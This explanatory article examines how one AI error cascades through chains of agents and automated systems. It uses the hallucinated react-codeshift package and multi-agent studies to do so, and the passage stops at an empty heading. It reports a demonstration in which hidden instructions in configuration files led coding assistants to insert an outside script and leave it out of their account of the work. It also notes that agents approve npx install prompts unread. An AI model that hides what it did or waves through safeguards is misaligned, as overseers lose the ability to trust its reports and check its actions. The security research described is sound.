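# How a single AI error spreads through chains of automated systems, and where checks stop it

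## What does it take for one AI error to spread?

In an AI error cascade, a single mistake by one system spreads to other systems that build on its output. Programs passed errors to each other long before AI, but the problem has taken a new form because language models now write much of the code, text and instructions that other programs act on, often with no person in between. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it produces false statements as fluently as true ones. Most of what researchers know about these cascades comes from experiments. Well-documented cases from ordinary use are rare, but one involves react-codeshift, a software package that did not exist.

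### A package that nobody wrote

Programmers install much of their code as ready-made packages from a package registry, a public store that supplies whatever its users have published under a given name. The registry for JavaScript is npm, and the npx command fetches and runs a package from it in one step.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido traced the name react-codeshift to one change made to a public code repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 "agent skills" written by a language model. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and acting on the results, and a skill is a text file of instructions that it loads for a particular kind of job. Eriksen found no sign that a person had reviewed the files. At least two contained an npx command for react-codeshift, as a way to update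 old code written with React, a popular library for building web pages.

Two real packages do this sort of work: jscodeshift, Facebook's general tool for rewriting code automatically, and react-codemod, from the React team. The model had apparently combined the two names, and the file paths in its command imitated those of the real tools. Such an invention is usually called a hallucination. This one was also the seed error, meaning the first mistake, which led to the later ones.

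Then people copied it. GitHub, the site that hosts the repository, lets anyone duplicate a whole project, which programmers call forking. By mid-January 2026 the command was in 237 repositories. About a hundred were forks that kept the file in its original place, and one user had put it into more than 30 of their own projects. That count overstates the spread, because a fork copies everything in a project whether or not anyone reads it, and no prominent project was among the copies. Two rarer variants are stronger evidence, because someone had to change the file as well as copy it. One person translated it into Japanese, and another replaced npx with bunx, a rival command, but left the invented name next to it unchanged.

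Skill files are written for agents to act on. A downstream consumer is any program, model or agent that takes another system's output as its input, and these files could have downstream consumers wherever someone had installed them. npx asks for confirmation before it installs anything new, but Eriksen observes that agents, like most people, say yes.

On 14 January 2026 Eriksen registered the package name, which a model had made up three months earlier, and published an empty package under it. A new package with no users typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirror sites and security scanners, and none afterwards. This one got about 74, then between one and four on each of the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. That is a reasonable reading, but the download counter does not record who ran the command, and people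 pasting it from the files would produce the same count. Five days is also a short period to judge from.

The error was nearly harmless until Eriksen registered the package name. Before that, the registry had no package under that name to send, so the command would fail visibly. Once the name was registered, the command worked. npm gives a name to whoever registers it first, so an attacker who got there before Eriksen could have filled the package with malicious code.

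A check is a point where a person or program tests an output before anything downstream may use it. Whoever added the 47 files could have looked up the packages in them, and so could each person who copied the files and each agent that loaded them. But a check by one copier protects only that copier and whoever copies from them. By contrast, four common commands for running packages, including npx and bunx, all fetch from the npm registry, so whoever holds the package name there decides what every copy of the instruction does. Engineers call a system with this kind of reach a hub. Eriksen's placeholder made all 237 repositories safe at once without changing any of them, and an attacker who held the name would have reached them all just as easily.

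Nobody was harmed, and there were only a few downloads a day, so the case is good evidence of how an error spreads but not of how much damage such errors do.

### Four routes

A chain is a set of systems in which the output of each becomes the input of one or more others. It can branch or loop back on itself. Errors move along chains by four main routes, which differ in speed and in the evidence they leave for investigators.

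An error spreads most quickly through a message from one agent to another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented but realistic example from a manufacturer's supply chain. An otherwise reliable forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The procurement agent works out the materials for 105,000 units and places rush orders at premium prices, and the inflated forecast goes on to the agent that schedules the factory. Each later agent does its own work correctly, but with a number ten times too large. The same thing can happen in a fixed sequence of model calls, whose components are not strictly agents because none of them chooses its own next step.

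Henderson and Nagpal, in *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, point out that an error can also persist after bad data is corrected, because an agent may have already saved plans or goals based on that data, and these go on shaping its actions in later sessions. In their example of a short, expensive chain, a planning agent hallucinates that the finance department has approved mass refunds, and an executing agent pays out thousands of them.

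The second route, which react-codeshift took, is through code and configuration files. It is slower than a message, but a file outlasts the conversation that produced it and reaches people who don't know where it came from. Files also tend to escape review. Eriksen notes that skill files get less scrutiny than code because they look like documentation, although an agent will execute the commands in them. Attackers can use this route too. SC Media reported on a demonstration in which Pillar Security researchers used invisible characters to hide instructions in the configuration files of AI coding assistants. The assistants inserted an outside script into the code they wrote and didn't mention it when describing their work.

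An error can also spread through training data. Once a model's output is public, developers may train a later model on it. The error then becomes a tendency of the new model, which nobody can remove by finding and deleting a sentence. Planting such material on purpose is called data poisoning. Model collapse is a gradual loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones.

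The fourth route is a shared model or tool. If twenty agents run on the same language model and one misreads a certain kind of chart, the others may well misread it too. Similarly, a database with a wrong entry returns the same error to every system that looks up that entry.

### Cascades and correlated failures

When the twenty agents share a model, they also share its weaknesses, so their mistakes can look as if they spread from one agent to another. This is a correlated failure: several systems fail on the same case because they share a model, data or a tool, even if none passes its error to another. Reid and colleagues list it separately from cascades, under the name "monoculture collapse". In a cascade, a seed error moves through consumers that accept it and build on it.

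One way to tell a cascade from separate errors is to ask whether the later mistakes would have happened without the first. If the first agent had read the bar chart correctly, the procurement agent would have ordered the right amount of material, so its mistake belongs to a cascade. But if twenty agents each misread the chart for themselves, correcting one would still leave nineteen wrong readings. This distinction affects where to put a check. A test at the handover between two agents can stop a cascade, but when each agent makes the error on its own, no error passes through the handover for the test to catch. A test that relies on the same model as the agents may also share their weakness.

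Real cases mix correlated failure with cascades. Aikido describes one that resembles react-codeshift on a larger scale. Language models kept recommending that users install a package called huggingface-cli. The real tool installs under a longer name, and PyPI, the Python package registry, had no package under the short one. A researcher named Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name as a test, and it drew more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. Many users presumably got the bad command straight from a model, each in a separate conversation, which is correlated failure. But Alibaba had also pasted the command into the instructions of one of its public repositories, and anyone who followed it from there was at the end of a small cascade. The download total does not show how many came each way.

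Eriksen could trace every copy of react-codeshift to one change in one repository, but nobody could do that for huggingface-cli, because the models would have kept producing the name even if every written copy had been deleted.

Security engineers' definitions of cascading failure do not quite agree. In December 2025, the non-profit OWASP (2025) listed it eighth among the ten most critical risks for applications built on agents. In the draft text of that entry, Henderson and Nagpal define it as a single error that propagates from one AI agent to another and leads to compound failures and system-wide harm. They count hallucinations, malicious inputs, corrupted tools and compromised memory as possible starting points. In a separate guide to scoring the severity of such risks, OWASP ties the term to "a security compromise in one AI agent" and treats spreading hallucinations as one sub-type.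 The draft's wider definition is more useful because an error can spread in the same way whether or not somebody planted it, and nobody attacked anything in the react-codeshift case.

The OWASP material gives little evidence of how often cascades happen in practice. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) states that the risks it lists are not theoretical and names a real incident or exploit for six of the ten entries, but cascading failure is not one of the six. The scenarios in the draft entry on cascading failure, which range from a trading firm to a hospital network, are hypothetical, and all of them begin with an attacker.

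### Consumers that nobody declared

The person who published the 47 skill files had no list of who was using them. Eriksen had to search GitHub for copies, and that search could find only public ones. This is an old problem in machine learning. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described it from experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* and called it "undeclared consumers". A team builds a model and makes its predictions widely accessible, for example in a log file. Engineers elsewhere, facing a deadline, feed that file into their own system without telling the first team, which then doesn't know that the other system depends on its model.

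If the model starts to go wrong, its owners cannot warn users they do not know about. A repair can also act as a seed error for consumers further down. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a signal that has been miscalibrated for some time, so that a model trained on it has learned to compensate. If the signal's owner corrects it without telling them, the second model keeps compensating and its output becomes wrong.

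Such links are hard to find because few tools detect dependencies on data. When one piece of software calls another, compilers and linkers, the programs that turn code into something a computer can run, can list the dependency automatically, but usually no tool does this when a program reads numbers from a log. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to an output, or requiring a formal agreement between its producer and each user, so that every user is identified before it can connect.

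Even that would miss some links. Sculley and colleagues imagine two investment companies, each with its own stock market prediction model. A bug in one company's model changes its bids, which move the prices that the other company's model takes in. The companies share no files or software, so neither sees a dependency to declare to the other.

Their account is based on engineering judgement, and they don't count how many undeclared consumers a typical model has. It also dates from a time when an engineer had to decide to make each connection. Henderson and Nagpal observe that an agent can link itself to new tools, data sources and other agents while it is running, creating dependencies its designers never mapped.

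### Why a false output passes where a broken one stops

Most existing software checks test the form of data. A program that expects a number will usually reject a word or an empty field, and if the program supplying the number crashes, there is no number to pass on. If the forecasting agent in the supply-chain example had returned "chart unreadable", an ordinary procurement program would have halted or raised an alarm. Instead, the agent returned 105,000, which is a valid number. Similarly, the package name react-codeshift followed npm's naming rules, and the command containing it was correct except that the package did not exist.

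To find either error, a check has to compare the output with something outside it, such as the original chart or the registry's own index. The output itself seldom helps with this. Sculley and colleagues complain that machine-learning systems pass their results around as bare numbers, when a prediction ought to carry information about which model produced it and how others should use it. Provenance is a record of where a claim, file or data item came from and what others have built on it. The figure of 105,000 reached procurement with no provenance, so nothing showed that it came from a picture of a bar chart rather than an order book.

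Errors spread more easily when systems communicate in plain language. A conventional program accepts a narrow range of inputs and can reject the rest, but a language model accepts any sentence, so a false one won't be rejected as invalid input.

A visible failure is safer than an undetected error, but only if the system that receives it responds appropriately. In a hypothetical scenario from OWASP's scoring guide, a customer-service agent passes corrupted data to agents that handle loans and fraud detection. Their validation catches the problem, but they misclassify the failure as temporary and keep retrying until the retries overwhelm the core systems and fraudulent transactions get through. The scenario illustrates a real weakness, since nobody had planned what the agents should do after validation caught the error.

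A plausibility check would catch some errors. A rule that holds back any forecast above three times the previous quarter's sales would probably stop the forecast of 105,000, but it would miss a misreading of 10.5K as 12.5K. Until 14 January 2026, looking up react-codeshift would have shown that no such package existed, but after that date the lookup would have found one. Eriksen therefore advises people who maintain skill files to confirm both that a package exists and that its publisher is the one they expect.

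## When does an error grow along a chain, and when does it die out?

At each handover in a chain, the receiving step may catch an error in its input or build on it, and it may also add an error of its own. How many outputs are wrong by the end of the chain depends on how often steps catch errors and how often they add new ones.

### A straight chain

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) analyses a chain in which each step works from the previous step's output, and every output is either right or wrong. The fresh error rate, g, is the probability that a step makes a mistake when its input is correct. The catch rate, c, is the probability that a check detects and removes an inherited error. Let m(t) be the share of outputs that are wrong after t steps.

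The next output can be wrong in two ways. The step may make a new mistake, which happens with probability g. Or it may do its own work correctly, with probability 1 − g, on an input that was wrong, with probability m(t), after the check missed the error, with probability 1 − c. Adding the two gives

m(t+1) = g + (1 − g)(1 − c) m(t)

Suppose each step makes a new mistake 2% of the time and nobody checks anything. The share of correct outputs shrinks by 2% at every step, so 33% of outputs are wrong after 20 steps, and more than half are wrong after 35. In a long enough chain, nearly every output is wrong, however small the rate of new mistakes per step.

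Now add a check that catches half of the inherited errors at each step. The share of wrong outputs stops climbing once the checks remove errors as fast as the steps make them. Setting m(t+1) equal to m(t) gives this resting point:

m* = g / (g + c − gc)

The formula gives 3.9% when g is 2% and c is 50%. It doesn't include the chain's length, so the result is the same for 20 steps or 2,000.

| Catch rate at each step | Wrong after 20 steps | Resting point |
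|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 10% | 16% | 17% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

Even a poor check greatly reduces errors in a long chain. Raising the catch rate above 50% helps much less, because a check on a step's input cannot remove a mistake the step itself then makes. A perfect check therefore leaves a 2% error rate.

The same formula applies to a single seed error. If the first input is certainly wrong and each check catches half of the errors, the probability that the output is wrong falls to 51% after one step, then to 27%, 15%, 9% and 7%, and approaches 3.9%. The seed error dies out, and the remaining errors come from new mistakes made along the chain.

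These figures are shares, however, and the number of wrong outputs can rise while the share falls. If every output has three consumers and each catches half of the errors it inherits, one error leads on average to 1.5 wrong outputs at the next step and 2.25 at the step after that. The number shrinks only if each consumer catches more than two thirds of the errors it inherits.

Anand and Singh assume that new mistakes and missed catches are independent of each other. The formula also treats an error missed by one check as no harder for the next check to catch, which is doubtful when every check runs on the same model. If every check missed the same half of all errors and always caught the rest, the average catch rate for a new error would still be 50%, but about 19% of outputs would be wrong after 20 steps instead of 4%.

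They compared the resting point with a simulation for 72 combinations of the two rates, using 200,000 simulated outputs for each, and the largest gap was 0.3 percentage points. The simulation follows the same rules as the formula, so, as they point out, the agreement confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about language models.

### Catch rates in chains of real models

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, come close to measuring a catch rate. They ran 500 short chains in which two or three language models wrote, one after another, about a topic such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original prompt and all earlier answers. Jamshidi and colleagues split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less factual support. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from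 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

Part of that fall comes from the order of the models. They evidently always ran in the same order, because LLaMA-3-70B's average score matches the average for third place to the last decimal, and GPT-5.3's matches the average for first place. The lower score in third place may therefore partly reflect LLaMA making fewer unsupported claims in any position. In a separate test that used all six orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it ran first and 0.33 or 0.34 when it ran last, which suggests that a little over half of the fall came from the chain itself.

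They also followed individual claims from one model to the next. The next model corrected 35% of them, softened 19%, dropped 11% and made 7% worse. The catch rate was therefore about 40% if all the dropped claims were true, and so not errors to catch, or just under half if they were all false. Despite the corrections, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because the models also removed or altered correct claims.

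These models could see the original prompt and answer it from scratch. The procurement agent in the supply-chain example lacked that advantage because it received a forecast of 105,000 units without the chart behind it.

Errors that survive can travel a long way before they show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed agent runs back to the point where each went wrong and reports a median of five recorded hops between the error's origin and its first symptom. In the runs from Who&When, a collection of failure logs, misread observations went furthest, with a median of 8.5 steps compared with 5 for invented facts, though there were only ten cases of misreading. A misread bar chart would be an error of this kind.

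The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every error that a step caught in time. If each check caught 50% of errors, about 3% would survive five checks. The errors in these runs may be the rare ones that survived, or the checks in those systems may have caught far fewer than half.

### Networks with loops

In a straight chain, an agent never gets its own error back. In many agent teams it can, because a coordinator reads the results of earlier tasks before handing out more, or because every agent reads everything in a group chat. An agent can then see its own mistake repeated in another agent's message, where it looks like confirmation.

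Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this with a model of the kind that epidemiologists use for infections. It follows one false claim through a network of agents. The adoption probability, β (beta), is the probability that a consumer treats an error in its input as true. The recovery rate, δ (delta), is the probability per round that a system which has adopted an error drops it. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the false claim in round t, then

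s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

The part before the plus sign covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it, and the rest covers an agent that newly adopts it. The symbol ∏ means a product, taken here over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. It gives the probability that none of them convinces agent i. With β at 0.4, one agent that holds the false claim convinces another 40% of the time, and two together convince it 64% of the time.

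In this model, one convincing message is enough to mislead a system, and correct messages from other colleagues don't lower the risk. That is reasonable for a claim nobody else mentions, such as a notice that a database has moved, but less so for a sum, where a colleague with the right answer would contradict the wrong one. Anand and Singh also extend their chain to a network of roles, but each new output there inherits from only one source. Loops therefore cannot amplify an error in their model, and the share of wrong outputs settles at a fixed level, as it does in a chain.

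Xie and colleagues derive their growth condition from the early rounds, when hardly any agent holds the claim. An agent's risk of adopting it is then roughly β times the sum of its colleagues' probabilities of holding it. From round to round the claim multiplies by about 1 − δ + βλ, where λ (lambda) is the largest eigenvalue of the network. That factor is greater than one, and the claim spreads, when

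βλ > δ

The largest eigenvalue measures how strongly a network feeds its messages back into itself. In a network of one hub and four workers, the hub reads every worker and each worker reads only the hub. Suppose the hub starts with a weight of 2 and each worker with a weight of 1, and every agent then replaces its weight with the sum of the weights it reads. The hub gets 4 and each worker gets 2. The weights double every round, so the largest eigenvalue is 2. It is 1 for two agents that reply to each other, and 4 for five agents that all read each other.

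Whether an error grows or dies out can therefore depend on the shape of the network. Suppose agents adopt a false claim 30% of the time and drop it 50% of the time. Between two agents, the claim dies out because 0.3 × 1 is less than 0.5. In the team with a hub and four workers, it grows at first by about 10% a round because 0.3 × 2 is more than 0.5.

A strictly one-way chain has an eigenvalue of zero. No agent sends anything back, so whatever weights the agents start with fall to zero at the end of the chain, and the growth condition can never hold. An error can still reach the last agent, because the condition describes only whether errors are amplified. When Xie and colleagues passed a codeword down a one-way chain of five agents, an average of 92% of the agents had repeated it after five rounds.

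The chance that an error gets through a chain in a single pass is β raised to the power of the number of links. At 0.92, the value fitted to this chain, an error gets through four links 72% of the time. At 0.5, it would do so 6% of the time.

### One outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then tested six software frameworks for building agent teams, with three or four agents in each. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, and counted the agents that repeated or relied on it. They did not count agents that mentioned the notice only to reject it.

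In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, which ran its agents in a fixed one-way order, an average of 89% did. The notice advanced one step at a time in the one-way pipelines. In teams with a coordinator, it went straight to the workers once the coordinator had adopted it, and in group chats every agent had it within three steps. Some of the teams that reached 100% included an agent whose job was to review the others' work.

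In CrewAI and LangGraph, the two frameworks with a coordinator, an error planted at the coordinator reached every agent. An error planted at a worker had an adoption rate of only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

The growth condition can explain only part of this difference. For a team of one hub and three workers, the size used here, the model predicts that an error seeded at the hub has only about 1.7 times the early effect of one seeded at a worker, whereas the measured ratios were 6 and 10. The model probably underestimates the ratio because it uses the same adoption probability for every link, even though workers take instructions from their coordinator and the coordinator doesn't have to accept what they report.

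If the low figures are shares of the four agents, they also imply that in many runs even the seeded worker did not repeat the notice, since a worker that adopted it and convinced nobody would account for 25%. LangGraph's coordinator calls on one worker at a time, so some seeded workers may have had little chance to speak.

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ in the codeword test, with five agents, five rounds and 20 trials for each shape of network. Adoption (β) ranged from 0.37 where all the agents read each other to 0.92 in the one-way chain. Recovery (δ) was between 0 and 0.025 in every network, which is so low that almost any loop will amplify an error.

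But the codeword was a random string that contradicted nothing, so nothing prompted an agent to drop it, and the test could hardly have found much recovery. The close fit between model and data is also weak evidence, because each fit adjusted two numbers to match four points on a curve. Separate fits to LangGraph and AutoGen with no protection switched on gave higher recovery values, 0.08 and 0.10, but these are still far below the 0.73 and 0.78 that would have stopped the growth.

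They also report that errors become harder to reverse over time. When they intervened at step 2, the team had built up 1.0 rounds of wrong material, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. But more wrong material will always have built up before a later correction, so these counts don't show that later corrections work less well.

### Orders and claims

The more serious difficulty is that Xie and colleagues put the notice into an agent's system instructions, the standing text that gives a model its role and rules. Developers train models to obey that text, so an agent that repeated the notice was doing what it was told. A mistake by another agent would instead arrive as an ordinary message.

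The researchers' own data suggest that this matters a lot. In another experiment, they inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it reached the team's final output. It did so in 0 to 12% of runs for almost every combination of framework and task. The exception was MetaGPT, a team modelled on a software company, where the claim reached the output in 47% of runs on mathematics problems. Deliberately disguised claims reached the output far more often.

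The two experiments measure different things, because a claim may persuade some agents without reaching the final output. Even so, the 100% figures are better evidence about errors that agents receive as orders than about errors in general.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, tested obedience more directly. In one of their systems, Table-Critic, one agent answers a question about a table, a judge reviews the answer, and another agent rewrites it if the judge objects. They changed the judge's system instructions to require unconditional trust in every answer, then put errors into the reasoning it received. With GPT-5, the system solved only 6% of the tasks it had solved without the interference. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3, it solved 71%, because the judge often objected despite its instructions.

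The ranking reversed when false statements were put into the agents' messages in MetaGPT and the instructions were left unchanged. GPT-5 kept 45% of its tasks and DeepSeek-V3 kept 23%, so even GPT-5 lost more than half. The two tests used different systems and are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a stronger model is more vulnerable than a weaker one to a wrong instruction and less vulnerable to a wrong claim.

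A single adoption probability hides these differences. It also combines steps that don't always happen together. An agent in the codeword test, for example, could send the string on without using it. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) instead follows one claim and records separately whether an agent received it, used it, sent it on or explicitly corrected it.

### Loops that repair

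Systems were more resilient in other experiments with planted faults. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems and measured how much worse the team did at coding, mathematics, translation and judging text. Performance fell by 23.7% in one-way pipelines, 10.5% in teams of equals that talked to each other, and 5.5% in teams with an agent at the top. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and tested only two systems of each type.

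Teams with a leader did best in Huang and colleagues' tests, while the hub was the weak point in Xie and colleagues', because the two studies made different agents faulty. Huang and colleagues put the fault in a worker, such as one of two debaters, so the judge above them still worked properly and could compare their answers. In two systems they also tried a fault in the agent that hands out the work. The coding score was then lower than with a faulty worker, at 25.3 against 29.3 in one system and 22.0 against 26.8 in the other. The direction agrees with Xie and colleagues' result, but the effect is far smaller.

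*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically. In its model, how far an error spreads depends on where it enters and which agent's output counts as the result, as well as on which agents are connected.

Huang and colleagues also found that more errors did not always do more harm. When they raised the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the systems wrote better code, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Sometimes the result was better than it had been without the planted error, because the agent that fixed the error also repaired an older bug.

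This kind of repair requires a way to send work back to an earlier step. MetaGPT passes work down a line of agents, and after Jia and colleagues corrupted its plan, it still solved as few as 44% of its tasks. Table-Critic, whose judge can send an answer back, still solved more than 89%. MetaGPT was writing code and Table-Critic was reading tables, so the ability to send work back may not explain the whole difference.

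Loops therefore amplify errors in Xie and colleagues' model and remove them in Jia and colleagues' experiment. Both results are possible because each pass through a loop creates another chance for a system to accept the error and another chance for a reviewer to catch it. In the growth condition, a link back from a good reviewer raises δ as well as λ. Because Xie and colleagues fit δ as a constant for each setting, their condition cannot be used to predict whether an added link will do more to spread errors or to remove them.

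Whether an error grows or dies out depends a good deal on whether the agents can go back to the evidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran more than 29,000 trials with recent models. In most trials, they deleted, delayed or altered a message between two agents. One team was a pipeline in which a worker's findings went through a verifier to a final decision-maker. A second added a direct link from the worker to the decision-maker. In a third, a supervisor delegated the task and judged the findings itself.

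With the extra link, the team still succeeded in 53.0% of the faulty runs, compared with 3.3% for the plain pipeline and 3.2% for the supervised team. The supervisor had only one worker's findings, whereas the judges in Huang and colleagues' teams had several answers to compare. Switching to a different language model fixed at most 4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to the layout with the extra link fixed 19 to 27%.

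The experiment's design favoured that layout, because five of the six fault types in the main runs affected the handover that the extra link bypassed. When Zhou and colleagues deleted a message earlier in the process, the extra link made almost no difference.

A loop back to the source helped with earlier faults. In one set of tasks, the worker looked things up on an administrative website and could visit a page more than once. Zhou and colleagues compared 110 runs of the pipeline and the supervised team in which they had deleted one of the worker's observations. In 82 of these runs, a later message supplied the missing kind of data, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The 28 runs without such a message all failed.

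## Why do later systems accept an error they are given?

An agent that can check the original evidence has a fair chance of correcting an error it receives from another agent. But many agents have only the previous agent's text, and by the time an error reaches them, it may no longer look like the original mistake.

### From a wrong number to an approved conclusion

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed errors through a pipeline of four agents that wrote reports on companies. A researcher agent extracted figures from the companies' filings with the US financial regulator, and was the only agent to see those filings. An analyst calculated growth rates and ratios from the figures, a writer turned the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency.

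In their example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3% over the year. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report as well structured and soundly reasoned. The 8.3% rise implies that costs were about $65.7 billion the year before. If that figure was right, Boeing's costs had actually fallen by 4%.

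The error gets harder to check each time it changes form. Anyone with the filing could check the $71.2 billion in a minute. To check the 8.3%, they would need to know which two figures it came from and repeat the calculation. The phrase about headwinds contains no number to look up.

To measure this, Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on 140 questions about real filings and altered 346 figures in the researcher's output before the analyst received it, changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. (The Boeing figure is off by only 12.8%, so it is probably an illustration and not one of the 346.) They then ran two detectors on every stage's output. One was GPT-4o, told to act as a forensic auditor and flag suspicious claims without seeing the filings. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

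| Output of | GPT-4o judge | Number matcher | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors missed 23.7% of the errors in the final output. The largest drop came at the first handover, where the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The reviewer changed little, which is unsurprising since it had nothing to compare the report with.

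Detection can also fall because the wrong number is no longer in the text. When Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on a different model without any checks, only 60.7% of the altered figures survived to the final report. If something similar happened here, the writer had left out some of the figures in the 23.7%, although a conclusion based on them could still be in the text. Singh and Pawar don't report how often the judge flagged correct figures, and a judge that flagged every figure would score well. The decline from stage to stage is better evidence than any single rate, and it fits their finding that checks between agents stop far more errors than one check at the end.

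### Why a better detector only partly helps

Singh and Pawar also compared five models as detectors on the researcher's output, where the errors were easiest to find. Llama-3-70B caught 51.4% of the errors, GPT-4o 72.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. Singh and Pawar describe this as a structural ceiling that no model can break through. That seems too strong, given the 36-point gap between the worst model and the best, and a newer model might well beat 87%.

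No model can detect some errors without the source. The four models for which Singh and Pawar give a breakdown detected 71 to 98% of altered percentages but only 49 to 86% of altered dollar amounts. A profit margin that is 12 points too high often looks odd, whereas $71.2 billion is an ordinary cost figure for a company of Boeing's size. A capable model can sometimes notice that a figure contradicts others in the same text, for instance if costs and profit add up to more than revenue. But if nothing else in the text depends on the figure, only the filing can show that it is wrong.

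### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The analyst in the Boeing example did its own sum correctly, but some models make new mistakes when their input already contains errors.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best model in this first test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

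Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier mistakes rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They argue that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that after many wrong sums the likely continuation is another wrong sum.

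Even Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, among the largest openly available models of their time, got worse as more of their earlier answers were wrong, though they were almost perfect at turn 100 when all of those answers were correct. Asking models to verify their own answers helped only partly, and removing the earlier turns from the context worked better. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

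Most leading models now reason in this way, so self-conditioning may be less of a problem than it was in 2025. However, the evidence that such reasoning prevents it comes from one family of models, and no replication on newer models seems to have appeared. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites the result and uses Qwen3 models of the same sizes, but does not repeat the experiment. It is also unclear how far self-conditioning carries over to a chain, because Sinha and colleagues presented the wrong answers as the model's own, and an agent might treat another agent's mistakes differently.

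If it does carry over, the formula for a straight chain underestimates the share of wrong outputs, because it holds the fresh error rate, g, constant. Suppose errors in the context raised g from 2% to 4%. In a chain whose checks catch half of all inherited errors, the share of wrong outputs would then settle at 7.7% instead of 3.9%.

### How doubt gets lost

A warning that a figure is uncertain would give later agents a reason to check it, but such warnings often disappear at the handover. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) offers a conceptual explanation, which is that an agent has to settle on something specific, such as a search query, a plan or a value for a form field, before it can pass work on. The next agent receives that choice without the doubts behind it and treats it as settled. The forecasting agent that misread a bar chart might have been unsure whether the label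 said 10.5K or 105K, but an order quantity can only be one number.

*Lost in Communication* (Emde and colleagues, 2026) compared the uncertainty of two agents, one that answered a question and one that passed the answer on, using four standard measures and three openly available models. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the content of the message was fixed. An operator who measures the last agent's confidence may therefore learn little about how unsure the first one was.

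A message's wording also changes as it passes between systems. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through a chain of 100 separate calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, each with the instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. They repeated the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details they tracked survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 handovers. Names and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions tended to disappear.

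In another of their studies, texts that began with different degrees of certainty all drifted towards moderate confidence, so tentative claims became firmer and overconfident ones weaker. People rated texts that had been through the chains as more credible than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them. A chain of 100 handovers is much longer than most in practical use, and an instruction to share the important parts makes a model more likely to drop the rest. Still, an agent that summarises its work for a colleague does much the same thing.

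Firm prohibitions can weaken in the same way. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a restriction always survived when the next agent received it directly. When the handover presented it alongside a deadline, or in a summary that left a later agent to sort out the approval, the restriction was weakened or lost in about a third of the 120 trials in each condition.

An obvious remedy is to pass the uncertainty on as a number. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* reports that agents solving a maze together did better when they exchanged probabilities for the possible moves than when each named only its preferred move. But the benefit can disappear if the probabilities are biased, and language models estimate their own confidence poorly. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' stated confidence rose by 5.5 points in discussions that ended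 in a correct answer and by 10.5 points in those that ended in a wrong one. The agents with wrong answers finished at nearly 90% confidence, so passing that number on with their answers would have given the next agent more reason to believe the errors.

### When checking is somebody else's job

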